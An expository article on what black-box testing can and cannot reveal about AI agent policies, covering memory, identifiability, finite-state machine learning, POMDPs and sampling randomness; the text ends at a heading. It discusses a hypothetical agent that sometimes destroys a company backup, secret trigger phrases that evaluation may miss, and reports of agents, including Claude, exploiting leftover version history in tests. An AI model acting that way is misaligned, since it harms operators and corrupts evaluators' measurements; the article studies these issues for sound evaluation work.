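# What Black-Box Testing Can and Cannot Reveal About an AI Agent's Policy

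## What a black-box evaluation observes and what it tries to infer

In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator gives an AI system inputs, records the outputs and draws conclusions without looking at the system's code or its weights (the numbers it has learned). Developers and independent auditors use such tests to judge what a system can do and whether it is safe to release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that voluntary outside audits of leading systems had mostly been black-box until then.

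For a system that answers single questions, the evaluator's record is a list of questions and answers. An agent repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. For example, it runs a command, reads the result, runs another, and may keep notes between sessions. Agents are harder to evaluate because their actions change the thing they work on, and their past can change how they act. A run is one execution of the agent on a task, from start to stop. The evaluator has a record of some runs and wants to draw conclusions about runs that have not happened yet. Whether the record supports those conclusions depends on what the evaluator could choose, what was recorded, and what the evaluator is willing to assume.

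### A server with a full disk

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a server and tells it to free 20 GB of disk space. The server holds 20 GB of temporary files, scattered across many folders, and one old 12 GB backup. Before starting, the agent reads a notes file it wrote in an earlier session, and the contents put it into one of two modes. In careful mode, it finds and deletes all the temporary files and nothing else. In hasty mode, it does the same in seven runs out of ten. In the other three, it deletes the 8 GB of temporary files that are easiest to find, and then the backup.

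The evaluator does not know about the notes file and scores each run by the space freed. A careful run frees 20 GB. A hasty run also frees 20 GB, either from temporary files alone or, three times in ten, from temporary files and the company's backup (8 + 12 GB), which the agent destroys. Every run therefore gets the same score, and more runs would not distinguish the two modes.

A score that also counted deleted backups would fix this particular case, but somebody has to think of backups beforehand.

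### Policy, history and memory

The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect and that produces its observations, which here means the server and its files. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far in a run. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the agent's possible next actions, based on the history and any memory the agent holds.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a very general version of this setup. A policy maps every possible history to a probability distribution over actions, and an environment maps a history and an action to a distribution over what the agent observes next. Write m for the memory that the agent brings into the run, and the policy becomes π(action | history, memory). If the agent observes and then acts at each step, the probability of a run of t steps is a product over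 the steps k = 1, …, t:

P(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ | m) = ∏ₖ μ(oₖ | hₖ₋₁) × π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁, oₖ, m)

Here oₖ and aₖ are the observation and the action at step k, hₖ₋₁ is the history before that step, and μ is the environment's rule. (If the agent also rewrites its memory at random during the run, one has to average over the memories it might hold.) A frequency in the record depends on both the environment's μ terms and the agent's π terms. If the server rejected one in ten attempts to delete the backup, a hasty run would destroy it with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. An evaluator who saw only that 27% of runs destroyed the backup could not tell how much of that figure came from the agent.

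A policy is deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to a single action, and stochastic otherwise. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that assuming determinism makes an agent much easier to model, because the same history always leads to the same action and simple structures such as decision trees can represent the agent. But the assumption excludes agents that randomise on purpose or make mistakes. In the disk example, the choice between temporary files and the backup is deterministic in careful mode and stochastic in hasty mode.

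Including m is useful even though Leike's policy already takes in the entire history, because the evaluator's record usually starts when the run starts, and the agent wrote its notes in an earlier session. A finite-state controller is a common way to represent what carries over. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) defines it as a finite set of memory states, an initial memory state, a rule that draws an action given the current memory state and observation, and a rule that then updates the memory. In *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012), the initial memory state is drawn at random, which is close to the position of an evaluator who does not know what the notes contain.

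*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms in agents built on language models, describes an agent that samples its action given a fixed system instruction, the current observation and whatever it has retrieved from an external store. The model's weights stay frozen while the store changes. Two agents with identical weights can therefore have different policies if one has saved something to its store that the other has not.

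Whether the store belongs to the agent or to its environment is partly a matter of convention. *AtomMem* (2026), which trains agents to manage their own memory, treats the store as part of the environment and resets it at each fresh start. Leike concedes that the clean split between agent and environment suits chess and video games better than it suits agents in the real world, which run inside the environment they act on. The disk agent, for example, keeps its notes on the disk it is clearing and could delete them. For an evaluator, the convention matters less than how the notes are handled in testing, because wiping them before every test shows only how the agent behaves without notes.

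### What the agent sees and what the evaluator sees

Partial observability means that an agent's observations do not reveal the full state of its environment. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) both assume partial observability for language-model agents, so their agents act on the history of their observations and actions instead of on the state itself. The disk agent, for example, can list the files in a folder but may have no way to see that a backup is the only surviving copy of last year's accounts.

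The evaluator, too, may lack information that the agent acts on. Albrecht and Stone give the examples of poker, where players can't see each other's cards, and robot soccer, where a player has to infer from the ball's movement that somebody passed it. Similarly, an evaluator who reads only the free-space counter has to guess at the deletions, and has no information about the notes file. Albrecht and Stone warn that a model's predictions can become very unreliable when the modeller doesn't know the factors behind an agent's decisions and can't reconstruct them from the observed history.

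### Kinds of black-box access

"Black-box" covers several kinds of access. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Watching.** The evaluator collects runs without choosing the situations. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls an evaluator passive who draws a fixed number of independent inputs from a test distribution and observes the outputs. With the disk agent, this would be a log of clean-ups on ordinary servers.
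2. **Choosing inputs.** The evaluator writes a list of tests in advance, and can include a server with only 5 GB of temporary files, on which the agent cannot reach its target without touching something else.
3. **Choosing inputs adaptively.** Each test may depend on the results so far. If the agent deletes an old backup, the evaluator can try a recent one next.
4. **Resetting.** The evaluator returns agent and environment to the same starting state before another run. For the disk agent that means restoring the notes file along with the disk. Without a reset, one test can spoil the next, a difficulty that Edward Moore analysed for simple machines in the 1950s.
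5. **Copying.** The evaluator duplicates the agent, in the middle of a run if need be, and tries different continuations on the copies. Copying includes resetting, since one can always keep an untouched spare.

Resetting can help even a tester who has no other control over the system. In *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (2023), the tester sees observations but not states, and at each step may only continue or restart. A strategy succeeds if, with probability 1, the tester restarts only finitely many times and the final run misbehaves in the specified way. It must do this for every finite random system that has some chance of such misbehavior.

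In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) defined a similar hierarchy of access for auditing programs that make predictions, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. At the first level, a medical board auditing the program sees only patients and outcomes. At the second it also sees the program's predictions for those patients, at the third it can query the program about patients it chooses, and at the fourth it can read the code. Dwork and colleagues proved, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, that a program that passes audits at the top two levels may have to be far more complex than the tests it faces. They take this as scientific grounds for giving auditors query access. The programs they study keep no memory from one patient to the next, so auditors do not need to reset them.

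White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect or change the weights and internal activations. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to taking a car apart as well as crash-testing it. Some developers might offer intermediate access, for example by revealing the probabilities behind each output, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box access.

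Cen and Alur argue that every meaningful audit needs at least black-box access. They point out that the same training data, training procedure or network architecture can yield models that behave quite differently, so only tests of the finished model produce evidence about that model. They also claim that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for an agent with memory. The match holds for the same input from the same starting state, but an agent tested with empty notes may later work from notes it wrote hastily. Srivastava analyzes systems of this type, whose outputs depend on an internal variable that is rarely active in testing but often active in use. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can try all the inputs, so evaluators rely on their own hunches about which ones matter.

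### When two agents look the same

Two policies are behaviourally equivalent when no experiment the evaluator can run would give different distributions of results for them. Computer scientists developed this idea for random processes well before anyone tested language models. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007) define two processes as equivalent if no finite statistical test can distinguish them, and prove that this definition coincides with an earlier one based on the probabilities of visible action sequences.

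Whether two systems are equivalent depends on which experiments the tester may run. Van Glabbeek (2001), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, catalogues many notions of equivalence and motivates them with different "button pushing experiments". *Testing Reactive Probabilistic Processes* (2010) describes a gambling machine that puts a prize behind one of two buttons, "head" or "tail", with equal probability, before the player presses one. Another machine might toss a coin to place the prize only after the player has pressed. A player who can only play again wins half the time on either machine, whichever button he presses. Under the equivalence defined in that paper, the timing of the toss makes no difference.

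No number of repeated plays can show whether the machine places the prize before the player presses a button or tosses a coin afterwards, but copying the machine just before the press can. The player presses "head" on one copy and "tail" on the other. If the machine had already placed the prize, exactly one copy gives a prize in every trial. If each copy tosses its own coin after the press, both give a prize in a quarter of the trials and neither does in another quarter.

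A feature of an agent is identifiable if unlimited data of the permitted kind would determine it uniquely. It is not identifiable if two behaviourally equivalent agents can differ in it. The disk agent's mode is not identifiable from the space-freed score, though the average space the agent frees is. The mode becomes identifiable from a list of deleted files, provided every run starts with the same notes. The wording of the notes is still not identifiable, because many different texts could produce the same deletions.

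Identifiability is a yes-or-no matter. To measure how far apart two agents are, statisticians use total variation distance: the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With a finite number of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. Take the two outcomes "backup survives" and "backup deleted". Careful mode gives them probabilities 1 and 0, hasty mode 0.7 and 0.3, so the distance is

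½ × (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3.

Srivastava derives the standard result that, if the two candidates are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the data they produce. After one run of the disk agent, this is 0.35. The best test guesses "hasty" if the backup disappears and "careful" otherwise, so it errs only when the agent is hasty but leaves the backup intact. The agent is hasty with probability 0.5, and a hasty agent leaves the backup intact with probability 0.7, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

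After five independent runs from the same notes, the distance between the two sets of results grows to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the error of the best possible test falls to about 0.08. For the space-freed score, the distance stays at 0 even after a million runs, so the best possible test is still no better than a coin flip.

### What the evaluator wants to know

People run black-box evaluations to answer at least four different questions, and a record that is enough to answer one may be nearly useless for another.

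One thing an evaluation tries to infer is what the agent usually does, averaged over the tasks, environments and memories it will meet in use. That average depends as much on how often each case occurs as on how the agent behaves in it. In Srivastava's notation, deployment risk is p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₀, where p is the share of cases in which the internal condition is on, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the expected losses with it on and off. If 40% of real sessions start from hasty notes, and the agent destroys the backup in 30% of those sessions and in none of the others, the risk is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0 = 12%. An evaluator whose test servers all start with careful notes would measure 0%, even if every run was recorded correctly.

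An evaluation may also try to infer the agent's capabilities, which are the outcomes it can bring about under stated conditions, each with its probability. The agent has the same commands and permissions in careful mode as in hasty mode, so it is presumably just as capable of deleting a backup, and a differently worded instruction might be enough to make it do so. One deletion during testing would prove the capability, but a hundred runs without one would not disprove it. The case that the capability is absent depends on how much elicitation the evaluator did, meaning work on prompts, tools or further training to bring out the agent's best performance. Successes can also mislead, because a program that had only memorised the test answers would leave the same record as one that works them out, but would fail on new questions.

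The agent may also cause side effects, which are changes outside the task. A score for the task will tend to miss them, so the evaluator has to compare the server before and after the run. Comparing file lists would catch the missing backup but not an altered password policy.

The mechanism that produces the behaviour is the hardest thing to infer. Casper and colleagues note that a black-box tester cannot study a filter on the system's outputs separately from the model behind it, and that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Experiments can still provide some evidence about the mechanism. An evaluator who knows about the notes file can swap one version for another, hold everything else fixed, and see the rate of deleted backups rise from zero to three in ten. That is decent evidence that the notes cause the difference,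 though it does not show how the model gets from a line of text to a deleted file. An evaluator who does not know about the notes file cannot run this experiment, and sees only that the agent deletes backups on some days and not others.

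## Unknown starting states

An evaluator who doesn't know about the notes file might still hope to discover its effects by testing for long enough. Edward Moore studied the simplest version of this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines are deterministic and have a finite number of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. The tester sees the inputs and outputs but not the states. These machines are far simpler than an agent built on a language model, so anything a tester cannot learn about them is unlikely to be easier to learn about the agent.

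### Telling two states apart

Two states are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them. If no sequence does, the two are behaviourally equivalent, and a tester can treat them as one state. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, prove that merging equivalent states gives a smallest machine with the same responses, unique apart from the names of its states. A machine is called minimal if every two of its states are distinguishable. A tester can recover at most the minimal machine, since many larger ones respond in exactly the same way.

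Moore proved that, in a machine with n states, n − 1 inputs are enough to tell any two distinguishable states apart. To see why, we can group together states that the tester can't yet tell apart. With no inputs, all n states are in one group. If allowing one more input doesn't split any group, longer sequences won't either, so every additional input must split at least one group until the splitting ends. There can be at most n groups, and so at most n − 1 splits. Chang (1963), in *Automata and Sequential Machines, A Survey*, reports that this bound cannot be lowered. To compare a state in one machine with a state in another, where each machine has n states, the bound is 2n − 1, because we can treat the two machines as a single machine with 2n states.

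So the tests can be short, but to find a sequence that separates two states, the tester needs a full description of the machine, including where every input leads from every state.

### When one run is not enough

Even with a full description, a tester may be unable to find out which state the machine started in. Consider a machine with three states:

| State | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Next state |
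|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | A |
| B | 0 | 1 | A |
| C | 1 | 0 | A |

Any two of these states can be distinguished. Input 1 separates A from B, input 0 separates A from C, and either input separates B from C. But the tester has to choose a first input. If he begins with 0 and sees 1, the machine started in C. If he sees 0, it started in A or B, but he can't find out which, because it is now in A either way and all later outputs will be 0. Beginning with 1 has the same problem, except that he can't separate A from C. If the three starting states are equally likely, he can identify the right one in a single run at most two times in three.

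Moore proved that there are machines in which any two states can be distinguished, yet no single experiment is certain to reveal the starting state. Calude and colleagues mention that physicists have used this result as a toy model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because making one measurement prevents making the other.

A reset solves the problem for the three-state machine. The tester applies 0, returns the machine to the same unknown starting state, and applies 1. The outputs are 0 and 0 from A, 0 and 1 from B, and 1 and 0 from C. Moore used the term "multiple experiment" for tests on several copies of a machine that all start in the same state, and here two copies would work as well as a reset.

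An agent that overwrites its notes file at the end of each session behaves a bit like this machine. After one session, an evaluator might know what the notes contain now, and so be able to predict the next session, but may still be unable to find out what they contained before that session. If the agent deleted a backup during the first session, further testing of the same agent might never explain why.

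### Distinguishing and homing sequences

Later work separated two things the tester might want to know. A distinguishing sequence is a sequence of inputs whose outputs reveal the state the machine started in, and a homing sequence is one whose outputs reveal the state it ends in. The three-state machine has no distinguishing sequence, but any single input is a homing sequence for it because the machine always ends up in A.

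Every minimal machine has a homing sequence, and Moore showed that it need be no longer than n(n − 1)/2. Suppose k states are still possible, given the outputs so far. A counting argument like the one above shows that n − k + 1 further inputs are enough to separate at least two of them, which rules out at least one. With all n states possible, one input is enough. With n − 1 possible it may take two inputs, and with two possible it may take n − 1. The total is

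1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2,

which is 3 for a three-state machine and 4,950 for a machine with a hundred states.

In this argument the tester chooses each input based on the earlier outputs. Chang reports that T. N. Hibbard proved that a tester who fixes the whole sequence in advance needs no more inputs in the worst case.

Distinguishing sequences, which identify a machine's unknown starting state, can be much shorter when they are adaptive. According to Yannakakis (2006), when an adaptive sequence exists, its length need only grow with the square of the number of states, whereas a sequence fixed in advance may have to be exponentially long. A fast algorithm can check from the machine's description whether an adaptive sequence exists.

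### Other machines that fit the same record

So far the tester has known the machine and only had to find its state. An evaluator who doesn't know the machine has a harder problem. Moore proved that, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further one.

These other machines are easy to construct. If the longest run in the experiment has 1,000 inputs, one such machine counts its inputs, behaves identically for the first 1,000, and then does something else. More testing only raises the number it has to count to.

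The argument fails if the tester knows a limit on the number of states, because a machine needs about a thousand states to count to 1,000. Moore showed that an experiment of bounded length can then identify the machine, provided it is minimal and every state can be reached from every other. But the tester has to get the limit from something other than the tests, and for an agent with a memory it is too large for such an experiment to be practical. A one-kilobyte notes file can have any of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different contents. In practice, an evaluator has to assume that nearly all of these make no difference to what the agent does.

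### Learning a machine from scratch

Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, from *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), learns an unknown machine efficiently if it has a reset and an equivalence check. The reset lets the learner try any sequence of inputs from the same starting state. In the equivalence check, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher who knows the unknown machine either confirms the proposal or supplies a sequence on which the proposal gives the wrong output.

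In the version for machines that give an output after each input, L* works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs that the learner has applied after a reset, and each column for a continuation. The entry records the machine's outputs during the continuation.
2. Treat sequences with identical rows as leading to the same state.
3. Extend each sequence that represents a state by one more input. If the result has a row that matches none of the known states, count it as a new state and extend it too.
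4. If two sequences have the same row but behave differently after one more input, add a column that separates them.
5. When neither problem remains, read a machine off the table and submit it to the equivalence check. If the check returns a counterexample, add it and all its beginnings to the table and carry on.

Each new proposal has more states than the last, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. The number of tests is polynomial in n, the number of possible inputs and the length of the longest counterexample.

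If the reset always returns the three-state machine to C, the learner starts there with the two single inputs as continuations. Straight after a reset, they give the row (1, 0). After one input of either kind, they give (0, 0), a new row and so a new state. After two inputs, the row is (0, 0) again. The learner has now done ten short tests and proposes a machine with two states, C and A. The teacher correctly confirms it, since no sequence of inputs from C would produce different outputs from the two machines.

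State B is missing from the result. L* learns only the part of a machine that inputs can reach from the reset state, and no input leads to B. An evaluator who used this reset for every test would get a verified and complete model that would still be wrong about a machine someone else had started in B.

*Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) develops faster learning and testing methods. These methods require a machine that is deterministic, responds to every input from every state, and can be reset reliably on request. Agents are often not deterministic, and resetting them reliably is harder than it looks.

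### Learning without a reset

In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993), Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how a learner can use a homing sequence instead of a reset. If the learner applies the sequence and gets the same outputs as on an earlier occasion, the machine must be in the same state as it was then, whatever happened in between. So the learner runs a separate copy of L* for each possible set of outputs. After each use of the sequence, the learner performs the next test for the copy that matches the outputs.

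The learner does not know a homing sequence at the start, because finding one requires a description of the machine. It therefore guesses a very short one. If the guess is wrong, the machine can produce the same outputs and end in different states, so repeating an old test will eventually give a different answer. The learner uses that contradiction to lengthen the sequence, which it has to do fewer than n times.

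Rivest and Schapire still need the equivalence check. They also assume that the machine can get from every state to every other, so no input can make part of it permanently unreachable. The three-state machine breaks this assumption. Its first input takes it to A, where it stays, and the learner would conclude that the machine outputs 0 whatever the input, which is true once the machine is in A.

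To use a homing sequence on an agent, an evaluator would give it a standard task before the real test and infer its state from its behaviour. The evaluator could ask the disk agent to clean a small practice server, then see which folders it skips. This would detect only differences that affect how the agent does the practice task, and the agent might write something in its notes during that task.

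### Combination locks

Real evaluators have no all-knowing teacher, and a combination lock shows how much the teacher helped. Suppose a machine accepts decimal digits and opens after the right 12 in a row. A wrong digit resets it to the start, and it outputs "locked" until it opens. It needs only 13 states, one for each number of correct digits from 0 to 12.

A tester who resets the lock before each attempt may have to try up to 10¹² codes. At one code a second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years. Each extra digit adds one state to the machine and multiplies the number of codes by ten. Until the tester finds the code, they can't tell the lock from a one-state box that never opens.

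L* would learn the lock quickly. After a few tests the learner would propose the box that never opens, and the teacher would respond with the code as a counterexample. Without such a teacher, a tester would need the exponential search to check equivalence. The lock is also consistent with Moore's bound of n − 1 inputs. A sequence of 12 digits separates its starting state from its others, but nobody can work out that sequence without knowing the code.

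Without a teacher, an evaluator can compare the proposed machine with the real one on random inputs, but these will almost never contain the code. The evaluator can also assume that the real machine has at most k more states than the proposed one and test systematically, but the number of tests then grows exponentially with k. A secret phrase that changes an agent's behaviour would be such a lock, and an extreme case of a rare trigger.

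The tester needs far fewer attempts if he can see the lock's progress. If it clicked after each correct digit, he could find the digits one at a time, with at most ten attempts for each, so 120 attempts would be enough instead of a trillion. For an agent, changes to the notes file might provide the same kind of information as the clicks. An evaluator who reads the file after every step may see a change of condition long before it affects the result.

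### Random systems with hidden states

When a machine's responses are random, a tester can't rule out a state from a single output and has to compare how often outputs occur instead. Yenigun, Yevtushenko and Kushik (2018) note that homing and distinguishing sequences are harder to find for machines that can respond in more than one way, though adapting the inputs to earlier outputs sometimes helps.

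The usual model for such systems is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has hidden states, and each action moves it to a new state with certain probabilities and produces an observation that may reveal little about the state. In most research, an AI agent chooses the actions and the POMDP models its environment. The mathematics is the same if an evaluator chooses the actions and the POMDP models the agent.

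Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, prove that in some cases even unlimited data cannot determine the hidden dynamics. Their counterexample has three states in a row and three actions. "Reset" moves the process to the left-hand state and outputs 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise. "Sense" gives the same output without moving the process. "Float" moves the process at random and always outputs 0. The middle and right-hand states therefore produce the same output for every action and differ only in where "float" leads.

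Shaw and colleagues give the probabilities for one such process and a transformation that turns it into another. Applying the transformation, and renaming two states so that they line up, gives the following probabilities for "float", rounded to three places:

| From | First process: to left, middle, right | Second process: to left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.526, 0.074 |
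| Middle | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| Right | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

These are different processes. From the middle, the first returns to the left half the time and the second only 47.5% of the time. But suppose the explorer resets, floats twice and then senses. The probability of seeing a 1 is

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.41

for the first process, and

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475 + 0.074 × 0 = 0.41

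for the second. The second process is more likely to reach the middle and less likely to come back from it, and the two differences cancel exactly. Shaw and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for every sequence of actions. The explorer has a perfectly reliable reset here, and it doesn't help.

Both processes give the same predictions for anything the explorer can observe, so an evaluator can use either to predict future outputs. However, one of them will give the wrong answer for how long the process stays in a particular hidden state. In experiments, Shaw and colleagues found that a standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, consistently produced models that predicted observations correctly but had the wrong hidden structure. Their own method avoids false precision by grouping states with the same outputs and estimating only the movements between groups.

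### Does knowing the start help?

Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study a problem closer to an evaluator's. They observe a decision-maker, such as a manager deciding when to replace bus engines, and try to infer both his costs and how the engines' hidden condition changes. They state that the hidden dynamics are identifiable if the modeller knows the number of hidden states and the initial belief, meaning the probability of each state at the start. To infer the costs as well, the modeller also needs to know the decision-maker's discount rate, the distribution of random influences on his choices, and the payoffs of one reference action. The paper leaves open what happens if the number of states is unknown.

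This seems to conflict with the counterexample. Shaw and colleagues' two processes each have three states and can start on the left with certainty, so the modeller could know the initial belief and the number of states and still be unable to tell the processes apart. Starting from several different known states would help. If an evaluator could put the process in the middle state and let it float once, it would return to the left in 50% of trials for one process and 47.5% for the other, so enough trials would distinguish them. Chang and colleagues' simulation has this kind of variety, because each of its 3,000 buses starts from a randomly drawn belief that the modeller can see.

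Chang and colleagues argue that the influence of an unknown initial belief fades as observations accumulate. Each new observation multiplies the disagreement between two modellers who started from different beliefs by at most η, where η is less than 1, so after M observations at most ηᴹ of it is left. If η is 0.5, ten observations reduce the disagreement to less than a thousandth of its original size. In their simulation, the estimates were almost the same whether or not the modeller knew the initial beliefs. Shaw and colleagues get a similar result by assuming that the explorer acts at random for a long time and that every state remains reachable.

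However, the influence fades only if the hidden state keeps changing. If the disk agent reads its notes but never rewrites them, its mode never changes, so η is 1 and the starting condition affects the thousandth session as much as the first. When the influence fades, later sessions provide less and less evidence of how the agent began, which is a problem if the evaluator is investigating something that happened in the first session.

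Newer methods use language models to guess the structure of the hidden process. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes *Pinductor*, a system in which a language model writes a POMDP as a computer program, including a distribution over starting states, and then revises the program to fit recorded runs. In the paper's experiments, it started from only ten recorded runs per task. But the system receives a list of the variables that make up the hidden state, such as an object's position or what the agent is carrying. An evaluator who did not know about the notes file would leave it off this list, and the method would have to explain the agent's behaviour without it. The system also checks the guessed starting states only indirectly, through the observations that follow the first action.

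### Starting states in agent tests

For an agent built on a language model, the starting state includes a good deal more than the prompt:

- **Memory files.** The disk agent's notes are one example.
- **Earlier context.** A test that begins in the middle of a conversation carries over everything before it, including any mistakes the agent has already made.
- **Caches.** A cache that only speeds up computation should make no difference to the agent's choices. A cache that stores whole responses can return an old answer, so that ten apparent runs are one run copied ten times.
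- **Leftovers.** Earlier runs may leave files, database entries, installed packages, background processes or a version history behind them.

Restarting the model clears the context but may leave everything else in place. The evaluator cannot reset some things, such as an email the agent has sent or a change it has made on somebody else's website.

*Demystifying Evals for AI Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some of the company's internal tests by looking at the version history left over from previous trials. Scores from those tests partly measured the ability to find earlier work. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some test repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs used to test coding agents, still contained later versions of the code with the bug already fixed. Agents had found these versions by searching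 the version history. Here too, the evaluators were wrong about what was present when the run began, although the fixes did not come from an earlier run.

People found both problems by reading what the agents had done. From the scores alone, they would have learned only that the agents were doing well. Other checks take less work. An evaluator can plant a uniquely named file in one run and search for it in the next, compare the full contents of the disk after each reset, or repeat the first test at the end of the series. If the success rate has changed by more than chance would explain, something has probably survived the resets. A single different result is weak evidence, because an agent that makes random choices, even just one at the start of a run, can behave differently between runs even after a perfect reset.

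A perfect reset can also hide behavior, though. If the disk agent is careful when its notes file is empty, an evaluator who empties the file before every test will never see hasty mode, just as L* never found state B.

How he could reach hasty mode depends on where the hasty notes come from. Suppose that the agent sometimes runs out of time, that this happens in 5% of sessions, and that it then writes itself a reminder to skip the slow folders, which makes it hasty from the next session on. Twenty separate sessions, each with an empty file, will all be careful. If the evaluator instead runs twenty sessions in a row without touching the file, the chance that the agent is hasty by the last one is

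1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62.

These twenty sessions are not independent, since one reminder affects all the sessions after it. To estimate how often the agent goes wrong, the evaluator has to run many such chains, reset everything between them, and count each chain as one observation.

If the hasty notes come from somewhere else, such as a colleague who edits the file, no chain that begins with an empty file will produce them, so the evaluator would have to add them. The simplest way is to collect notes files from agents already in use and start some tests from each.

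## Randomness in the agent's own choices

Some of an agent's choices are random, so an evaluator has to repeat the test to learn how often the disk agent deletes a backup. What the repeats reveal depends on where the randomness enters and how long its effects last.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how this makes agents vary between runs. At each step the model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model turns the scores into probabilities:

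pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it favours the token with the highest score. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
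| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a token with these probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. In top-p sampling, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, this agent would never deny the request at temperature 1, because the other three moves already add up to 98%. At temperature 2 they add up to only 92%, so the agent would deny it about 8% of the time. An evaluator who uses different sampling settings from those in deployment is therefore testing a different policy.

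The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that turns an initial number, called the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. If the seed, model, context and arithmetic are the same, the output is the same. The seed is therefore part of the starting state, and an evaluator has to change it between repeats.

An agent's choices often remain random at temperature 0, even though the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives a total that rounds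 up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

The order of additions can depend on how many requests a server processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* notes that the same prompt can therefore produce different text at temperature 0, depending on whether it runs alone or in a batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes the varying outputs of nearly all hosted models mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size.

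A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by six percentage points on one run, but "have" led by a hundredth of a point on another. They tested four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations, compared with zero when using 32-bit arithmetic.

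Software can also keep the order of the additions fixed, but this makes it slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version that also accepts a seed for each request. An evaluator testing through someone else's service usually can't choose either remedy.

An agent may randomise on purpose. A security agent might inspect servers in random order so that an intruder can't predict which one comes next. It could generate that order by running a random-number command, even if its own token choices were deterministic.

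### Three agents with the same success rate

Suppose that the disk agent starts with an empty notes file and chooses between careful and hasty mode by flipping a fair coin. Suppose also that the command log shows which mode it was in. An instance is one copy of the agent, which can do several tasks in a row and remember them. Here are three ways the agent could use its coin:

- **Keeper** flips once when the instance starts, stores the result and uses it for every task.
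- **Flipper** flips again before every task.
- **Imitator** flips on its first task. After that, it looks up what it did last time and does the same.

| Agent | Hasty on a single task | Hasty on both of two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 50% | 50% |
| Flipper | 50% | 25% |
| Imitator | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who starts a fresh instance for every task will measure 50% for all three agents, however many tests they run. If a company instead uses one instance to clean 100 servers in a row, it can expect 50 hasty clean-ups on average from each agent. But Flipper will almost certainly be hasty on between 35 and 65 of the servers, while Keeper and Imitator will be hasty on all of them or none.

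Giving each instance two tasks is enough to identify Flipper, but even two thousand tasks would not distinguish Keeper from Imitator.

### Kuhn's theorem

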